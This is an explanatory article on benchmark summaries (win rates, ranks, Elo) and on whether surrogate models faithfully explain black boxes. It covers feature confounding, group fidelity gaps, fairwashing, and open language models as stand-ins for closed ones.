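Win rates are closely related to average ranks. A model's rank on a data set is one plus the number of models that beat it, so with $k$ models and an average rank of $\bar{r}$,

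$$\text{win rate} = \frac{k - \bar{r}}{k - 1}$$

*TabBioMed* (2026) compares 21 models on 94 biomedical data sets. TabICLv2 has the best average rank, 8.011, which corresponds to a win rate of 65%. But TabDPT has the highest mean score once the data sets are put on a common scale, so which model comes first depends on the summary used.

A model's win rate, unlike its mean accuracy, depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. Suppose A beats B on six of ten data sets, so their win rates are 60% and 40%. Then a third model, C, is added. C loses to both on those six data sets, and on the other four it loses to B but beats A. B has now won 14 of its 20 comparisons and A has won 12, so B leads by 70% to 60%, although A still beats B on six of the ten data sets.

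Missing results can have a similar effect. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for models that learn from tables, includes some models that can't run on every data set. It fills each gap with the result of a random forest with default settings, a deliberately modest substitute, so the other models are compared with the forest on those data sets.

Mean scores avoid this dependence on rivals if they use a fixed scale. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) reports a mean score of 0.786 for the best language model with publicly available weights, and adding new models will not change that model's score. But averaging brings back the problem of whether a point on one task is worth the same as a point on another.

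Many tabular benchmarks now report several summaries together. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) lists six for TabArena, including pairwise win rates, average ranks, and Elo ratings, which come from chess. Under the standard Elo formula, a model with rating $R_i$ should beat one with rating $R_j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. Each model has only one rating, which means that Elo can't represent a circular result. It would rate the three surrogates in the earlier example equally and predict that each pair would split its comparisons evenly, although one surrogate in every pair wins two out of three.

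Another measure on these leaderboards is "improvability", which *TabAbax* (2026) defines as the gap between a model and the best method on each data set. Unlike win rates, it reflects the size of each loss, so a model that always finished a close second could have a low (good) improvability without winning on any data set.

*TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports Elo ratings, win counts and improvability on TabArena's 51 data sets. EXAONE-Tabular has an Elo rating of 1747, with an interval from 1693 to 1817. A model rated at the top of that interval would have an expected win rate of only 67% against one rated at the bottom, so small differences in rating mean little.

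The benchmark splits each of the 51 data sets several times, which gives 816 tasks. The 36 smallest make up 71% of the data sets but provide 681 of the tasks, so they would have 83% of the weight if every task counted equally.

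## What agreement on predictions leaves open

Win rates, gains and fidelity all start from a comparison of predictions. Someone who reads a surrogate as an explanation takes a further step, from "the surrogate predicts what the black box predicts" to "the surrogate shows how the black box decides". Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The surrogate agrees with the black box on nearly all the test cases.
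2. It would agree about as often on the other cases the reader cares about.
3. Models that agree on all these cases rely on the same features in the same way.
4. The surrogate's rules therefore show how the black box decides.

Fidelity measures how often the two models agree on test cases, and averaging it over classes checks that the agreement doesn't come mostly from the common class. Whether the agreement extends to other cases depends on which inputs the researcher tested. It can fail in a new population, as it did in Eshbaugh's lowest-income districts, or in a small group within the original one. The weakest inference is that models with the same predictions use features in the same way, because this can be false even when the agreement is almost perfect.

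### Two features that almost coincide

Suppose a hospital has a different black box, which predicts "positive" for every patient prescribed blood-pressure tablets. The surrogate predicts "positive" for every patient diagnosed with high blood pressure. Among 1,000 patients, the prescription and the diagnosis nearly always occur together.

| | Prescription | No prescription |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Diagnosis** | 190 | 5 |
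| **No diagnosis** | 5 | 800 |

The models agree on 990 of the 1,000 patients, so fidelity is 99.0%. Balanced fidelity is 98.4% and Cohen's kappa is 0.97. Yet the surrogate identifies the wrong feature, and testing more patients from the same hospital would only confirm these figures without revealing the error.

The error matters as soon as the two features stop occurring together. If half of the 190 patients with both features stopped taking tablets and changed their diet instead, the black box would flag 100 patients instead of 195. The surrogate would still flag 195, and fidelity would fall to 89.5%.

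A tree learner with access to both features and all 1,000 patients would split on the prescription, since that split reproduces the black box exactly. The tree can split on the wrong feature if an analyst has dropped the prescription to keep the model short, or if the training sample is too small. In a random sample of 100 such patients, there is a 37% chance that every patient has both features or neither, which leaves the learner no basis for choosing between them.

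Artificial cases can expose the error. If a generator drew the two features separately, the models would disagree on 31% of its cases. But small trees trained on such cases are often less accurate, so a researcher may need one set of artificial cases to train a surrogate and another to test it as an explanation.

### External and internal fidelity

In *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) distinguish external from internal fidelity, following a 2019 paper by Messalas and colleagues. External fidelity is agreement on predictions, which earlier sections call fidelity. Internal fidelity is how well an explanation matches the process the black box uses to reach its predictions.

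Internal fidelity is harder to measure because nobody has a readable record of the black box's decision process. One approach is to test an explanation method on a model that is already transparent. In an example from Velmurugan and colleagues, a decision tree classifies a patient as diabetic after testing only glucose level and number of pregnancies. An explanation that named glucose, age and weight would have a recall of 50%, because it found one of the two features the tree used, and a precision of 33%, because the tree used only one of the three features it named. However, a method that scores well on a small tree may still explain a neural network poorly.

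Another approach is to remove or alter the features that an explanation marks as important and measure how much the black box's output changes. This is fairly easy with text, where a researcher can delete a word. A model for tabular data usually needs a value in every column, so the result depends on which replacement value the researcher chooses.

For a surrogate, the most direct approach is to apply the same explanation method to both models and compare the results. SHAP, for example, divides each prediction into contributions from individual features. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, a typical measure is the average overlap between the two models' most important features. DFKI's catalogue also lists a comparison of counterfactuals, which are changes to a case that would reverse the prediction. In the blood-pressure example, removing the prescription reverses the black box's prediction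 but not the surrogate's.

These measures can give very different results for the same two models. Suppose both models also give a little weight to age and smoking. The black box's features in order of importance are prescription, age, smoking and diagnosis, and the surrogate's are diagnosis, age, smoking and prescription. Two of the top three features match, an overlap of 67%. But only one of the six pairs of features is in the same order in both rankings. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, is therefore (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67.

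Bonasera and Carrizosa found a similar conflict when they compared four methods for reducing a random forest of 500 trees to at most four rules. They averaged the results over 14 data sets. In the table, a tree counts as represented if the rules include at least one of its conditions, and feature overlap is an F1 score against the forest's most important features.

| Method | Disagreement with the forest | Trees represented | Feature overlap |
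|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SIRUS | 5.4% | 6.4% | 0.571 |
| RuleFit | 9.7% | 17.8% | 0.259 |
| Bonasera and Carrizosa's method | 10.7% | 35.5% | 0.546 |
| NodeHarvest | 17.9% | 11.2% | 0.152 |

SIRUS has the best external fidelity and feature overlap but represents the fewest trees. Bonasera and Carrizosa's method does best on representation, a measure they introduced. It chooses rules partly because their conditions recur throughout the forest, which gives it an advantage on that measure. SIRUS allows only a few thresholds for each feature, so its rules may test the right feature at a slightly different value, which the measure doesn't count. Its low representation score of 6.4% is therefore weak evidence that its rules misrepresent the forest.

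### Language models as stand-ins for each other

Researchers who study commercial language models make the same inference from predictions to reasons. They usually can't inspect a closed model's internals, so they examine an open model and assume the findings carry over. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They didn't train any of these models to imitate another, so the open models are surrogates only in the sense of stand-ins.

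Their main test used 3,270 passages, each with a true-or-false question. For every question, they recorded each model's log-odds for "true" against "false". Prediction agreement is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds across all questions. To measure agreement on reasons, they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. Attribution agreement is the squared correlation between two models' changes in log-odds.

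Across the 55 pairs of models, median agreement was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. Deleting single words instead of sentences gave medians of 0.719 and 0.168. Over seven test settings, prediction agreement was higher than attribution agreement in 360 of 385 comparisons. Random variation explains almost none of the shortfall in attribution agreement, because even the pair with the noisiest outputs could have scored about 0.91 if both models had identical reasons for their predictions.

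The contrast between the two measures is less clear than these medians suggest, as the results for subsets of the questions show.

| Questions | Prediction agreement | Attribution agreement |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

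Two competent models both give high log-odds when the answer is "true" and low log-odds when it is "false". This alone produces a strong correlation over all questions, but the effect disappears when every question has the same answer. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that prediction agreement over all questions mostly measures agreement on the answer. The results therefore don't establish that models generally agree more on answers than on reasons, but they do show that high agreement on predictions overstates how far one model's reasons apply to another.

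In a second experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction agreement of 0.84 on 400 difficult questions about whether one statement follows from another. When the researchers rewrote the instructions at the start of the prompt, the resulting changes in the two models' log-odds had a squared correlation of only 0.095, so the effect of new instructions on one model was a poor predictor of their effect on the other.

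Similar internals aren't sufficient evidence of similar reasons either. Attention weights, which control how much each word contributes as a model processes the text, had a median agreement of 0.904 between open models. But one model's average attention to a sentence barely predicted how deleting that sentence would shift another model's answer, with a squared correlation of 0.002. This is partly because attention can't indicate the direction of an effect. It predicted the size of the effect somewhat better, with a squared correlation of 0.199.

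Chlenski and colleagues ranked the questions by how strongly the answer of Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the top third, Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance and 63% from choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question. On the remaining questions, the two models matched 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the questions on which they matched.

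Qwen was also a poor guide to other models' mistakes. Among the top third of questions, when a closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, the same sentence was the most influential for both only 40–49% of the time, depending on the closed model. A stand-in is therefore least informative when it is used to find out why a closed model fails.

### Groups that a surrogate copies badly

An average can hide poor agreement on a group of people as well as on a group of questions. In the running example, the surrogate disagrees with the black box on 52 of 1,000 patients, so overall fidelity is 94.8%. If 100 of the patients belong to a minority and 30 of the disagreements fall among them, fidelity is 70% for the minority and 97.6% for everyone else.

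Balagopalan and colleagues looked for such gaps in their four data sets on income, intensive care, reoffending and the bar exam. They compared the sexes in the first two data sets and racial groups in the other two, and excluded group membership from the features. They used half of each data set to train the black boxes, 30% to train the explanation models, and 10% each to tune and test them. The explanation models were small decision trees, generalised additive models (GAMs, which add up a separate curve for each feature), LIME and SHAP. The table shows how many percentage points the lowest group fidelity fell below the overall figure.

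| Task | Black box | Tree | GAM | LIME |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Income | Logistic regression | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Income | Neural network | 1.1 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Intensive care | Logistic regression | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Intensive care | Neural network | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Bar exam | Logistic regression | 3.7 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
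| Bar exam | Neural network | 11.5 | 13.5 | 21.4 |

Most of the gaps are small. The large ones come from neural networks, mainly on the bar exam data, which have five racial groups instead of two. That test set has about 2,000 students, so the smallest groups probably contain few of them. This makes their figures imprecise, and the lowest of five imprecise figures tends to look worse than it is. SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, because its contributions then add up exactly to the black box's output. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited the number of features, as people often do to make an explanation readable.

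With trees and GAMs, the worst-served group was the larger one in three of the four comparisons on income and three of the four on reoffending. A researcher who checks only the smallest group could miss the problem.

Balancing the groups in the surrogate's training data did not reliably reduce the gaps. Making the black box fairer seemed to work better. On the bar exam data, the average difference in the tree's fidelity between racial groups was 3.9 points for an ordinary network and 0.8 for a fairer one, both trained without repeating the records of students who failed. The original network had a difference of 7.4 points, but it is a less suitable comparison because it was trained with those records repeated.

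Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated an admissions officer who sees a prediction and an explanation for each law-school applicant. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger gaps in the accuracy of the officer's decisions, but the effect was small and largely follows from the assumptions. The simulation assumes that a poor explanation, compared with a good one, lowers the officer's accuracy from 92.8% to 90% when the black box is right and raises it from 65% to 68% when the black box is wrong. If the black box is right 95% of the time, a 15-point drop in fidelity means about four fewer correct decisions per 1,000 for a group. The figures for good explanations come from a study of beer reviews, and those for poor explanations are the researchers' estimates.

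Dai and colleagues also found in 2022 that explanation quality can differ between groups of people. The 2026 language-model results show that it can also differ between kinds of question.

### Surrogates that make a black box look fair

A common measure of unfairness is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. Balagopalan and colleagues prove a simple relation between the surrogate's gap and the black box's. With positive predictions coded as 1 and negative ones as 0, and with bars for averages within groups $A$ and $B$,

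$$\text{gap}(g) - \text{gap}(h) = \overline{(g-h)}_A - \overline{(g-h)}_B$$

The surrogate therefore shows the right gap only if its errors shift both groups' rates by the same amount.

A surrogate with high overall fidelity can still fail to reproduce a difference in how the black box treats two groups. Suppose 900 loan applicants belong to group A and 100 to group B, and the black box approves 50% of A but only 30% of B. A surrogate that copies every decision except that it approves 20 more applicants from B would have 98% fidelity, but it would approve 50% of each group and so would not show the black box's 20-point gap.

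Measuring fidelity in each group would expose this surrogate, since its fidelity is 100% for A and 80% for B. But a surrogate can have equal fidelity in both groups and still hide the gap in approval rates. Suppose the groups have 500 applicants each, with the same approval rates as before. A surrogate that rejects 50 applicants from A whom the black box approves, and approves 50 from B whom the black box rejects, has a fidelity of 90% in both groups, yet it approves 40% of each. Detecting this requires the direction of the disagreements as well as their number.

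A company could deliberately train such a surrogate for both fidelity and equal approval rates, then publish it as an explanation. Balagopalan and colleagues connect their work to this risk of "fairwashing", a term in the title of a 2019 paper by Aïvodji and colleagues. Surrogates trained only to imitate the model seem less likely to hide a large gap. On the income data, the logistic regression's positive rates for the two sexes differed by 17.5 points, and the tree's errors changed this gap by only about 1.1 points. For the neural network that predicts reoffending, the gap between racial groups was 21.8 points and the change was about 1.4 points.

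A surrogate can also mislead while reproducing the gap perfectly. If the black box uses an applicant's race and the surrogate uses a postcode that almost always corresponds to it, the approval rates will match, but race will not appear in the explanation.

### When agreement on predictions is enough

Some users don't need to know why the black box makes its predictions. A hospital that wants to forecast how many patients the black box will flag next month can use the blood-pressure surrogate, which matches 99% of the black box's predictions as long as diagnoses and prescriptions continue to coincide. Across the 55 pairs of language models, the rankings by prediction agreement and by attribution agreement had a correlation of 0.94, so a researcher could also shortlist candidates by prediction agreement, which is easier to measure.

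Other uses require evidence that overall fidelity doesn't provide.

| Use of the surrogate | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Forecasting decisions on similar cases | Fidelity for the classes and groups of interest |
| Forecasting decisions in a new population | Fidelity on cases from that population |
| Telling people how to change a decision | Whether the same changes reverse both models' predictions |
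| Finding the causes of the black box's mistakes | Fidelity on the cases it gets wrong, and a comparison of the features used there |
| Judging whether the black box treats groups equally | The black box's own rates for each group |
| Showing that the black box ignores a feature | The black box's response when only that feature changes |

For the last two, a researcher who can query the black box directly should do so. In the blood-pressure example, reversing the prescription entry in all 1,000 records would change every prediction the black box makes, while reversing the diagnosis would change none. Many of the altered records would describe unusual patients, such as people on tablets for a condition they don't have, and a more complicated black box might behave differently on those records than on real ones. The researcher should therefore also examine the ten real patients who have only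 one of the two features.
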